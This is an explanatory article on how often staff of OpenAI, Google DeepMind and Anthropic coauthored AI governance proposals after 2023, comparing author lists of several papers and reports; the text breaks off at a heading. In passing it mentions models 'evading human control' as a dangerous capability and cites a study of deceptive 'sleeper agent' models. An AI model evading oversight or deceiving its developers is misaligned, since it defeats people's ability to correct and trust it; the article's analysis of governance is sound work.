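# Frontier-lab coauthorship of AI governance proposals since 2023

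## What counts as lab coauthorship, and what is said to have declined

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company rules through which governments and AI developers try to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of its ideas first appeared in published proposals, which are papers, reports and open letters that recommend what governments or companies should do. These proposals concern the products of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, which makes Gemini. Microsoft and Meta also train large models, and their staff have coauthored some of the same proposals. Including them raises any count of lab coauthorship, so it is clearer to count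 them separately and name them where relevant.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, set out how governments might regulate the most capable models. Its coauthors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Microsoft's chief scientific officer. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for national AI regulators with real powers. Nearly all of them were affiliated with a university or research institute. Academics also led the International AI Safety Report, a survey of evidence for governments first published in January 2025. Those who claim a decline are generalising from such cases, saying that the best-known governance proposals after 2023 had few or no authors from frontier labs.

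By contrast, company involvement in AI research as a whole has grown. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) labelled the affiliations on papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They found at least one industry author on 27.65% of the papers over the whole period and on more than a third in 2024. These figures cover all kinds of companies and only language research, so they are just background, but they do show that company names were not disappearing from author lists everywhere.

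Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer to the subject in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (the three frontier labs, Microsoft and Meta) or six American universities. They noted "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities, and some evidence that the output of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But most of what they call governance research is technical work on making models safe and reliable. Neither study isolates texts that recommend policy, so testing the claim requires going through such texts one at a time.

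Which texts count as governance proposals is debatable. Strictly defined, a governance proposal recommends something. Bengio, Clare and colleagues state in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, that they make no specific policy recommendations, so under the strict definition its lack of lab authors is not evidence about proposals. The report is still part of the discussion because governments requested it to inform their decisions on AI and because it is among the most prominent joint texts in the field.

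### Why the names matter

Lab employees know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how a company tests a model before release, what the tests cost and how often they fail. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts early that year, Wei, Ezell and colleagues regard some industry participation in policymaking as desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a view into the companies. They also describe how companies exploit knowing more than regulators do, for instance by withholding information about training data or publicising only favourable examples. A coauthor from a lab can make some of this knowledge public. A recommendation to test models before release is also more credible if one of its writers has run such tests.

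Readers may also take a lab's name on a paper as a sign of what the company would accept. If an OpenAI employee helps write a paper that considers licences for advanced models, a legislator may infer that OpenAI would accept them. That inference is shaky. Anderljung and colleagues warn in a note to their author list that inclusion implies neither agreement with every claim in the paper nor endorsement by anyone's employer. Wei and colleagues observe that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A reader can safely conclude only that the employer did not stop the paper and that somebody inside thought the idea worth arguing for.

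The objection to lab authors is that they have a stake in their papers' conclusions. In 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of company influence on policy, and in 10 they named company influence over academic research. Wei and colleagues approached nobody who then worked at a developer of general-purpose models, so these counts reflect outsiders' views of the companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) used a more direct measure, authors' financial ties. Of the 17 position papers on the ethical or social effects of AI in the journals it searched, 10 had an author with past or present financial ties to a large technology company. The count includes faculty awards and old consulting work, so slight ties weigh as much as a salary.

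Concern about bias is greatest when a company tie is undisclosed. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a 2024 article whose seventeen authors wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopt strict AI rules. Five of the seventeen had company roles that the article did not list. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had cofounded AI or data firms. In October 2024 a disclaimer was added that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving personal views, but it did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues do not show that these ties shaped the argument, but they object that a policymaker might have read the article differently had the ties been disclosed. So fewer lab names on papers need not mean less company influence, and a reader who sees only university affiliations may be worse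 informed than one who sees "OpenAI" on the title page.

### Authors, signatories, reviewers and advisers

An author is a person whom the text names as one of its writers, though the bar for authorship varies. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) granted it for "substantive ideas and/or work", including detailed feedback and attendance at a workshop on the draft. Elsewhere, someone who gave only feedback would be a reviewer, meaning a person or company that comments on a draft without deciding what goes into it. The frontier labs had that role in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose writers took up reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. Authors may also thank an adviser in the acknowledgments for help at any stage. No Anthropic employee is an author of the 2023 paper, but its acknowledgments include Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder.

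A signatory endorses a finished text without having written it. Because agreement is their whole contribution, signatories in one respect commit themselves further than the 2023 coauthors, who expressly reserved the right to disagree with parts of their own paper. News reports tend to blur the difference between signing and writing. InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) uses the verb for "sign" to describe what the people who wrote a September 2026 paper on automated AI research did.

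Large reports add further roles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists its steering committee, writing coordinators and secretariat under separate headings. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the frontier labs, is on the steering committee. A count of lab employees would miss him because he works for no lab, yet someone who steers a text may affect it more than most of its writers. Much also depends on the convenor, the person or body that starts a joint text and chooses whom to invite.

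People write or sign in a personal capacity when they take part as individuals and state that their employer is not bound. According to InfoCom, contributors to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* took part on these terms. The September 2026 paper, which the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) put on its website, lists Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among its contributors. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on it. Such a paper has lab coauthors in the sense that lab staff contributed to the thinking, but it shows very little about what the companies will stand behind.

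Coauthorship is hardest to count when someone holds university and company posts at the same time, because papers differ in which affiliations they print. The 2023 paper lists OpenAI alongside the law professor Gillian Hadfield's university affiliations. The *Science* paper lists only academic affiliations for the computer scientist Jeff Clune and mentions his role as a senior research adviser to Google DeepMind in the acknowledgments. Dawn Song is a recent example from outside the frontier labs. The Singapore list of August 2026 gives her affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley, and a month later InfoCom described her as Meta's vice president for AI research and co-director of a Berkeley centre.

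A workable rule is to count any named author as a lab coauthor if a frontier lab employed them when the text was published, though this gives awkward results in some cases. Anca Dragan, another author of the *Science* paper, joined Google DeepMind after the manuscript was finished, so the rule counts her as a lab coauthor of a text she wrote as an academic. A policy researcher who resigned a month before publication would not count, even if the text was finished before they left. The rule also doesn't settle how to count contractors and part-time advisers.

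The result also depends on how lab authors are counted. Strauss and colleagues use a fractional count, which credits each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. They allow each author one affiliation, so someone at both a lab and a university is counted under only one. Suppose a proposal has twenty authors, including one lab employee, one professor with a part-time post at the lab, and one person who left the lab the month before. Three more lab employees reviewed the draft. The proposal has one, two or three lab authors, depending on whether the professor and the former employee count, and its fractional count is 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. If reviewers are included, four to six people with lab ties took part. Without the full-time employee, a strict yes-or-no count would change to "no lab authors", while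 the fractional count would fall by only 0.05. The claim of a decline, worded as "few or no authors", is based on the measure most sensitive to one or two names.

### Six explanations and what each would lead one to expect

If lab names did become rarer on prominent proposals, several causes could explain it, and each would leave different evidence. Some concern the companies' politics, including their opposition to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. Publication review, also discussed below, is a company's internal check on what its staff may publish.

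| Explanation | Timing | Labs that withdraw | Texts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying replaced papers | Gradual, as lobbying grows from 2023 on | Those that build the largest lobbying operations | Joint proposals for binding rules; companies' own policy papers multiply |
| Opposition to particular bills made joint proposals awkward | Around the fight over a bill, chiefly 2024, with recovery afterwards | Those that opposed the bill | Proposals that resemble the bill; others continue |
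| Publication review tightened | A sudden drop after a lab changes its rules | Those that changed their rules | Everything the staff publish, technical work included |
| The staff who wrote such papers left | Some months after the departures | Those that lost policy staff | Governance papers; the same people reappear under new employers |
| Convenors wanted independent authors | From the first project with such a policy | All labs alike | Official and consensus reports; lab staff remain as reviewers |
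| There was no general decline | No break | No consistent pattern | Only a few famous texts; lesser-known joint papers keep their lab authors |

A rise in lobbying is not enough to support the lobbying explanation, because a company can lobby and still let its staff write papers. Wei and colleagues treat advocacy, agenda-setting and influence through academia as separate channels that companies may use at the same time. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns by which companies bend regulation to their interests, including lobbying, and found 249 instances in 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. These findings are evidence of pressure on regulators, but showing that lobbying replaced joint papers would require evidence that the same policy teams or arguments moved from joint papers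 to lobbying.

Opposition to a bill would discourage coauthorship more narrowly. A company fighting mandatory safety tests in a legislature has reason to dislike a paper by its own staff that recommends them, because the bill's supporters can quote it. That motive fades once the bill fails, unless similar bills follow, and it doesn't apply to papers on unrelated subjects.

Tighter review and the loss of staff are hard to separate, since researchers may leave because they can no longer publish, but tracking individuals helps. If former lab employees keep writing governance papers from universities and think tanks, departures explain at least part of the decline. If those who stay also publish less on technical subjects, tighter review is the more likely cause, though other explanations are possible. Strauss and colleagues link the drop at Google DeepMind to both competitive secrecy and its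 shift from pure research to the Gemini product.

Convenors seldom publish their invitations, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a lab researcher was never asked, declined, or was refused permission by their employer. A stated rule on independence would settle the question for a given text. Without one, the best available sign is whether the labs still sent comments as reviewers, which would suggest that they were willing to engage and that someone else had decided against lab coauthorship.

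The last explanation is that the things that make a text famous may also make it less likely to have lab authors. Government sponsorship and eminent academics bring a report attention, and they also make it more likely that its convenor will look for authors without company ties. A list of the best-known texts could therefore include few lab authors even if lab staff were writing as many governance papers as before. Testing this requires looking at less famous papers too.

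All of these explanations require care with dates. Joint papers take months to write and publish; Dragan, for example, changed employers between manuscript and publication. An event in the summer of 2024 cannot explain the author list of a paper that was already in print that May.

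## The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation* is the obvious starting point for measuring any decline in frontier-lab coauthorship. OpenAI posted the white paper on its website on 6 July 2023. Later that year, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, by Helen Toner and Tim Fist, called it the main existing paper to propose regulation of frontier AI. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Fist, who was also one of the white paper's 24 authors, worked at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

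### Earlier joint papers

Lab staff had been writing proposals with academics and think tanks for some years by then. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how outsiders could check what AI developers claim about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems. Building on a workshop held in April 2019, they made ten recommendations, including that developers share information about incidents and run red-teaming exercises, in which people look for ways to misuse or break a system. They wanted governments mainly to fund more computing power for academics, so that academics could test industry's claims. None of the recommendations calls for a regulator or a licence.

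Ten of the 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation and five listed Google, together about a quarter of the total. Two of the five corresponding authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, were at OpenAI, and a third, Jasmine Wang, had done part of the work while there.

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting software flaws or helping someone build a weapon, and for any inclination to use them harmfully. Companies would use the results to decide whether to train or release a model, and should delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough. In a mature system, a risky training run could need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator, but most of the advice concerned what companies should do themselves. Ten of the 21 authors worked at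 Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic, so 62% were lab staff.

Many of the same people went on to write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Seven of its authors had worked on the 2020 report and seven on the May 2023 paper; Shahar Avin, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung worked on all three. Leung was at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, in 2020 and at OpenAI by 2023. Allan Dafoe, who coauthored the two earlier texts, went from Oxford to Google DeepMind. The labs therefore appear on the 2023 author lists partly because they hired people who already wrote such papers.

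### How the paper was made

Six people led the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*. The other eighteen qualified under its broad rule for authorship, which included people who gave detailed feedback. Anderljung and colleagues state that names are listed alphabetically within each group, so the order is uninformative and the marks beside the names are more useful.

One asterisk beside a name marks a significant contribution that included writing, research, convening and setting the paper's direction. Anderljung, of GovAI, has one, as do Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, both of OpenAI. Two asterisks mark editing, convening, detailed input and setting direction. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, the economist Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have two. Lab staff therefore helped write the paper and set its direction. A dagger marks the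 corresponding authors, Anderljung and Korinek, who both came from outside the labs.

The statement that authors need not endorse every claim was also broader than the one Brundage and colleagues made in 2020. Theirs exempted the corresponding authors, who did stand behind the whole report, while the 2023 statement covered everyone, including the lead authors. Anderljung and colleagues give the size of the group as the reason, and they did disagree on substance. Some of them wanted to define frontier AI by whether developers were aiming for new and broad capabilities, rather than by how dangerous those capabilities might be. A week after publication, Avin (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, released an interactive diagram of how regulatory mechanisms could fit together. He described himself as a non-lead author of the joint paper and the diagram as his own opinionated take.

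OpenAI associated itself with the paper somewhat more than the disclaimer implied. It listed the paper among its publications, which one critic in an online discussion read as a partial endorsement. O'Keefe also helped present the paper at a GovAI webinar that summer, where he and Anderljung summarised it and discussed its merits with two outsiders, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a research institute. OpenAI could easily have kept more distance from the proposals, though none of this committed it to supporting a licensing law.

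### Counting the authors

Eight of the 24 authors are listed with companies that develop AI models. Leung, O'Keefe, Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are listed with OpenAI, Barnhart and Lewis Ho with Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz with Microsoft, and Sara Hooker with Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language-model company Cohere. Yonadav Shavit is listed only with Harvard, but a note says he did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI.

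| Who counts | Authors | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI developer, plus the OpenAI contractor | 9 | 38% |
| Any AI developer, printed affiliations only | 8 | 33% |
| The same, without Cohere For AI | 7 | 29% |
| Frontier labs only, so without Microsoft as well | 6 | 25% |
| Frontier labs, without Hadfield | 5 | 21% |

Leaving out Hadfield is the most debatable step. The paper lists three affiliations for her: the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute (an AI research institute in Toronto) and OpenAI. If each affiliation gets a third of her credit, the frontier labs' fractional count is 0.22, which is between the values in the last two rows of the table.

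The share of company authors ranges from 21% to 38% depending on the counting rule, so a comparison with later papers needs the same rule throughout. Counting nine company authors here but only full-time employees of the three frontier labs on a 2024 paper would produce a decline that is partly an artefact of the method.

The choice of rule matters much less for the lead authors. Three of the six were full lab staff in every row of the table, and OpenAI employed two of the three people marked with a single asterisk. Later policy changes at OpenAI and staff departures, such as Brundage's, could therefore matter more to papers of this kind than one would expect from the raw shares.

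The 34 people thanked in the acknowledgments include Anthropic's Jack Clark, as well as Dafoe and Toby Shevlane, who had both signed the May paper as Google DeepMind staff. Staff from all three frontier labs appear on the title page or in the acknowledgments, but only two of the labs have staff listed as authors.

### What the authors proposed

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. Dangerous capabilities might include enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, or evading human control. Because the definition covers models that could have dangerous capabilities, the proposed duties would begin before anyone knew whether a particular model had them.

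Many existing and proposed rules apply to AI according to where it is used, such as in law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues think such rules would miss part of the danger from frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, and developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Capabilities also spread fast. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues want oversight to start during development, since thieves can also take a model before release.

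They propose three building blocks for regulation:

- **Safety standards.** Governments would support a process in which AI developers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives write standards and keep revising them. The standards could later become legal requirements.
- **Registration and reporting.** Regulators need to know what companies are building. They could start with voluntary disclosure and go on to mandatory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers.
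- **Enforcement.** The mildest option is voluntary certification. A supervisory authority could go further by naming companies that break the rules, fining them or barring them from the market. The strictest option is a licence, which a company would need before it released a frontier model widely and possibly before it developed one.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also suggests what the first standards should contain. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. Outside experts would also examine the model, and the results would determine whether and how the company could release it. If a model posed severe risks that the developer could not confidently reduce, the developer should not deploy it and should consider deleting it. After release, companies would keep checking the model, for instance by repeating a lighter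 version of the assessment every three months.

Anderljung and colleagues welcome self-regulation as a first step but consider it probably insufficient for frontier models, and probably for the best models of 2023 as well. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft thus coauthored a paper arguing that governments should not rely on their employers' voluntary efforts.

Anderljung and colleagues, however, consider licensing warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they warn that applying it to existing systems could burden developers excessively. They do not say which agency should regulate. They give 10^26 computing operations, more than anyone had used to train a model at that time, as an example of a threshold, but do not firmly recommend it. The same figure later appeared in the reporting rules of President Biden's executive order of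 October 2023 and in California's SB 1047.

It is also unclear whether such rules would hurt or help the labs. A licence costs money and can be refused, but it also keeps out competitors who can't afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and suggest subsidies for smaller developers and powers to stop abuses of market dominance. They also acknowledge the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, rules based on it may favour them. The remedies they propose include cooling-off periods for staff who move between regulators and companies, and detailed consultation of academics and civil society before governments adopt any of the ideas. In a summary for GovAI, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager named the three companies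 whose employees had helped to write the paper and called readers' suspicion of bias "healthy".

### What the coalition cost

The critic in the online discussion found the proposals unambitious, called the support for licensing half-hearted, and complained that the paper did not specify when a company should stop a training run. Two of the coauthors replied, both speaking for themselves. Justin Bullock, then at the University of Washington, accepted that the proposals were not ambitious and said the aim had been to find steps on which a very mixed group could agree.

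Anderljung was more explicit about the trade-off, writing that having many coauthors on a contentious subject often weakens the recommendations, but that he thought a broad coalition was worth it. He himself thought governments would need stronger versions of the proposals, including something like licences or prior approval for releasing models and ideally for training the riskiest ones. He added that loud calls from industry for burdensome regulation can backfire because people may suspect ulterior motives.

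His account doesn't show that the lab authors in particular weakened the text. The same critic had praised *Model evaluation for extreme risks* without reservation, although lab staff wrote a larger share of it. Bullock pointed out that the May paper was more about what companies should do, while the July paper was about what governments should do. Lab authors may find it easier to recommend a pause that their own company would control than one that a regulator could impose, but neither author said this. Disagreement among 24 people would also explain the caution.

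In January 2024 the two corresponding authors, Anderljung and Korinek, returned to the subject without any lab coauthors in an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare. Their proposals were more specific than the joint paper's. They wanted a new federal regulatory body, probably in the Department of Commerce, and suggested that for the riskiest systems companies might have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe enough. They thought it inappropriate to leave the regulator to prove that a model is unsafe. Working without company staff may have let them go further, but they might have written much the same article with O'Keefe or Leung, because much had happened in six months. The executive order had given them something to build on, and they thought the crisis on OpenAI's board in late 2023 had exposed the shortcomings of self-regulation.

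Labs also contributed to governance proposals in 2023 without coauthoring them. Toner and Fist enlisted staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors to the workshops they ran that summer. They wrote up the conclusions under only their own names and noted that they did not speak for the other participants. They judged that a register of large models was ready for legislation but that licences to train frontier models were not. Toner was an unpaid member of OpenAI's nonprofit board at the time, but by the usual counting rule their text has no lab coauthor.

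## The 2024 Science paper on extreme AI risks

On 24 October 2023, less than four months after OpenAI posted *Frontier AI Regulation*, another group of 24 authors published recommendations on the same subject, this time with no company affiliations listed. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called for government oversight of the most capable AI systems and much more spending on safety. The short preprint appeared eight days before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. *Science* published a longer version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul.

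### How the group came together

Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, who appear to have run the project, were early in their careers. Brauner was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford. Mindermann was at Oxford and at Mila, the Montreal research institute where Yoshua Bengio was then scientific director. Their names come last in the author list, with asterisks for equal contribution, and the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* article, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, lists them as the interview contacts. It is unclear whether the idea was theirs or Bengio's.

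Bengio and colleagues did not publish a rule about whom to invite. Brauner (2024), in *How Do We Manage the Risks from Advanced AI Systems*, an article for the British magazine Science in Parliament, describes an international effort by scientists and governance experts but doesn't explain how anyone was chosen. On LessWrong, an online forum that carried the preprint, a coauthor's first reason for having worked on the paper was that its authors were leading academic researchers from the West and China, with "no participation from industry". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and another coauthor, told TIME that the authors wanted to offer clear thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests".

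These remarks are the best evidence that the absence of lab staff was deliberate. Both describe how the authors saw their paper when the preprint came out, before anyone argued about a decline in lab coauthorship. But neither mentions a lab researcher whom the organisers turned away, or one who declined.

The organisers worked with lab staff on other papers. Bengio coauthored *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with ten Google DeepMind employees in May 2023, and in July he coauthored a paper on international institutions for AI with Lewis Ho and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. Brauner and Mindermann coauthored *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic-led technical study of deceptive models that came out in January 2024, between the preprint and the *Science* article. If the organisers kept lab staff off the *Science* paper,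 it was probably because a company's name on a joint appeal to governments would have raised doubts about motive.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed an earlier appeal, a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Russell told TIME that the October paper was different because governments had since accepted that the risks were real and were asking what to do about them. It is easier for a chief executive to agree that a risk exists than to sign a list of duties for their own company, and signing such a list would presumably be harder still for an employee.

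It is also unclear how much most of the 24 coauthors wrote. TIME first called the document an open letter and corrected this to "paper" on the day of release, but its article still describes the roboticist Pieter Abbeel as having signed it. Abbeel, who had not signed the earlier letters, said the paper's cautiously optimistic tone suited him better. Some coauthors may therefore have acted more as signatories than as writers.

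### Who the authors were

The *Science* article has 25 authors, the original 24 plus Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley. All are affiliated with a university except Ashwin Acharya, who is at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Nineteen are computer scientists, among them Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Gillian Hadfield, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao study law or public policy. The authors also include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics who died before the article appeared. Four authors work at Chinese universities.

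In the acknowledgments of the published version, Bengio and colleagues declare several company posts that their listed affiliations omit. Five need a closer look because of their dates or the companies involved.

| Author | University | Company post | Held in October 2023? | Held in May 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | No, she joined after the manuscript was written | Yes |
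| Jeff Clune | British Columbia | Senior research adviser, Google DeepMind | Unclear, no start date given | Yes |
| Gillian Hadfield | Toronto | Senior policy adviser, OpenAI, 2018–2023 | Unclear, no month given | No |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Cofounder of Covariant, a robotics company | Yes | Yes |
| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Hebrew University | Chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems | Unclear, no start date given | Yes |

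Dawn Song and Darrell, both at Berkeley, also declare company posts, though not at frontier labs. In May 2024, six of the 25 authors (24%) held a post at some company. Only Dragan and Clune held one at a frontier lab, which is 8% of the authors, or 4% without Clune, who was an adviser. In October 2023, between zero and two of the 24 authors held a frontier-lab post, depending on when Clune's began and Hadfield's ended.

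The *Science* article had far fewer lab authors than *Frontier AI Regulation*, however one counts them. By printed affiliations alone, the frontier labs' share fell from 25% to zero. A fractional count that splits Dragan and Clune evenly between their universities and Google DeepMind puts the share at 4%, down from 22% for the 2023 paper. The drop was larger among lead authors, since three of the six people who led the 2023 paper were lab staff, while Brauner and Mindermann, who led the *Science* article, were both in academia.

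Dragan's case shows the effect of timing most clearly. She was listed under Berkeley in October, but by March 2024 she had coauthored a paper with Allan Dafoe and Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind on testing models for dangerous capabilities. She had probably joined the company by then, two months before *Science* published the article.

Hadfield, by contrast, stopped working for a lab. The July paper listed her OpenAI affiliation, but the October preprint listed only her Toronto ones. According to the declaration in *Science*, her work for OpenAI ended in 2023, but it is unclear whether she had left by the time the preprint came out. She coauthored both papers, so part of the drop in OpenAI's count between them comes from the change in her listed affiliations. Hinton also left a lab, having worked at Google until May 2023.

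Under the looser standard of *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which counted past funding from large technology companies as a tie, at least one more author would qualify. Google funded Sören Mindermann's doctorate, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's affiliate profile, *Sören Mindermann*. Five authors, including Hinton and Hadfield, belong to Toronto's Vector Institute, which has both industry sponsors and public funding, according to the institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). These ties are weak and would be a poor reason to call the article an industry paper.

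"Mainly academics" is accurate if it means that academics led the work and nearly all the authors had university posts. "No participation from industry" is too strong, and Russell's "reasonably free" is the better description, because Abbeel was president of Covariant when he coauthored the preprint.

### What they asked for

Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, the request to companies that drew most attention. They also wanted companies to make if-then commitments, in which a developer specifies in advance the safety measures it will take if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability. Outsiders would scrutinise these commitments, which were meant to serve until regulation was ready.

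The paper would give governments more responsibilities. Brauner's summary of the published article lists mandatory reporting of large training runs, a registry of frontier systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. Independent auditors would have access to models during training as well as before release. Developers would be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

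Before deploying a frontier system, a company would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and military software already do this. Brauner says the burden of proof should fall on companies because current tests can miss dangers and governments may not be able to quickly build the expertise needed to find them.

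The University of Oxford press release adds two proposals. The first is much better funding for regulators. The US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million at the time, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. The second is for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Legislators could then pass rules without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve.

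Bengio and colleagues say governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, restrict what those systems may do autonomously in important social roles, and halt their development or deployment. The first version of the preprint included licences and the power to pause development. In a later version, they added the limits on autonomy, extended the power to halt development to cover deployment too, and put the onus on companies to show that their plans kept risks acceptably low. The recommendations became tougher between October 2023 and May 2024, while the list of authors hardly changed.

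Much of this overlaps with *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Bengio and colleagues cite. Both papers favour registration, whistleblower protection and outside scrutiny of models, and both reserve licences for the riskiest systems. TIME observed that the October recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. Lab authors had therefore not blocked most of these ideas a few months earlier. The clearest difference is the demand about research budgets, which has no counterpart among the three building blocks of the July paper. A lab employee could hardly have made that demand without publicly criticising their own company's spending. Hadfield, who had recently been an OpenAI adviser, made that criticism in the University of Oxford's 2024 release, where she calls a third the minimum and complains that labs spend far less on safety than on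 making their systems more capable.

The two groups also differed on the companies' interests. Anderljung and colleagues conceded in July that licences might concentrate power in the firms that held them. When TIME similarly objected that licensing would favour large companies, Bengio called this "completely false", because the burden would fall only on those building the largest models. His worry about regulatory capture was that companies would influence legislation and make it too weak. That worry is a good reason to keep company staff out of a paper that tells legislators what to do.

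Russell was blunter when *Science* published the article. He said it called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", and he dismissed the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, saying that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies. His contrast between government and industry rules fits the article's main demands but not its if-then commitments, which are voluntary undertakings by industry, if only as a stopgap. It also does not distinguish the article from the lab-coauthored 2023 paper, in which Anderljung and colleagues had likewise judged self-regulation probably insufficient.

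### Testing the explanations by date

The preprint, public by 24 October 2023, had 24 authors. All of them are also authors of the Science article, which added only a professor. The absence of lab staff therefore cannot be explained by the companies' opposition to SB 1047, the California safety bill introduced in February 2024, or by the 2024 disputes over what current and former lab employees could say in public.

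Stricter publication review is harder to rule out, because a company can tighten review without telling anyone. But in July 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind let staff coauthor a paper that discussed licensing. Stricter review would explain the October author list only if both labs had changed course within about three months or judged this paper very differently. Dragan remained an author after moving to Google DeepMind, although the article proposed that governments be able to halt AI development. The company may have regarded the article as finished work, so her case is weak evidence of what new work it would have let her start.

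Lobbying was already under way in 2023, so it could have played some part, but only if a lab had been asked to contribute and had preferred to press its case in private. There is no sign that this happened. The departure of policy staff explains at most one or two names, such as Hadfield's.

The date and the coauthors' own remarks are consistent with the organisers wanting independence, but a group chosen purely for prestige might have looked much the same. The University of Oxford release lists the coauthors' distinctions, and the group includes the world's most-cited computer scientist, China's first Turing Award winner and writers of standard textbooks. Most people with such credentials work at universities. The coauthors' fame helped the article find readers, and it now has 232 citations in the academic database Scopus, according to the Hebrew University's record. Prestige is unlikely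 to fully explain the group's makeup, because the LessWrong commenter valued the absence of industry for its own sake.

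## The International AI Safety Report

The British government released the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in May 2024, the same month *Science* published its article on extreme AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, the article's first author, chaired the report, and Sören Mindermann, who had helped lead the article, was its scientific coordinator. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report's lack of lab authors is one of the main examples behind the claim that lab coauthorship has declined.

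### How the report is made

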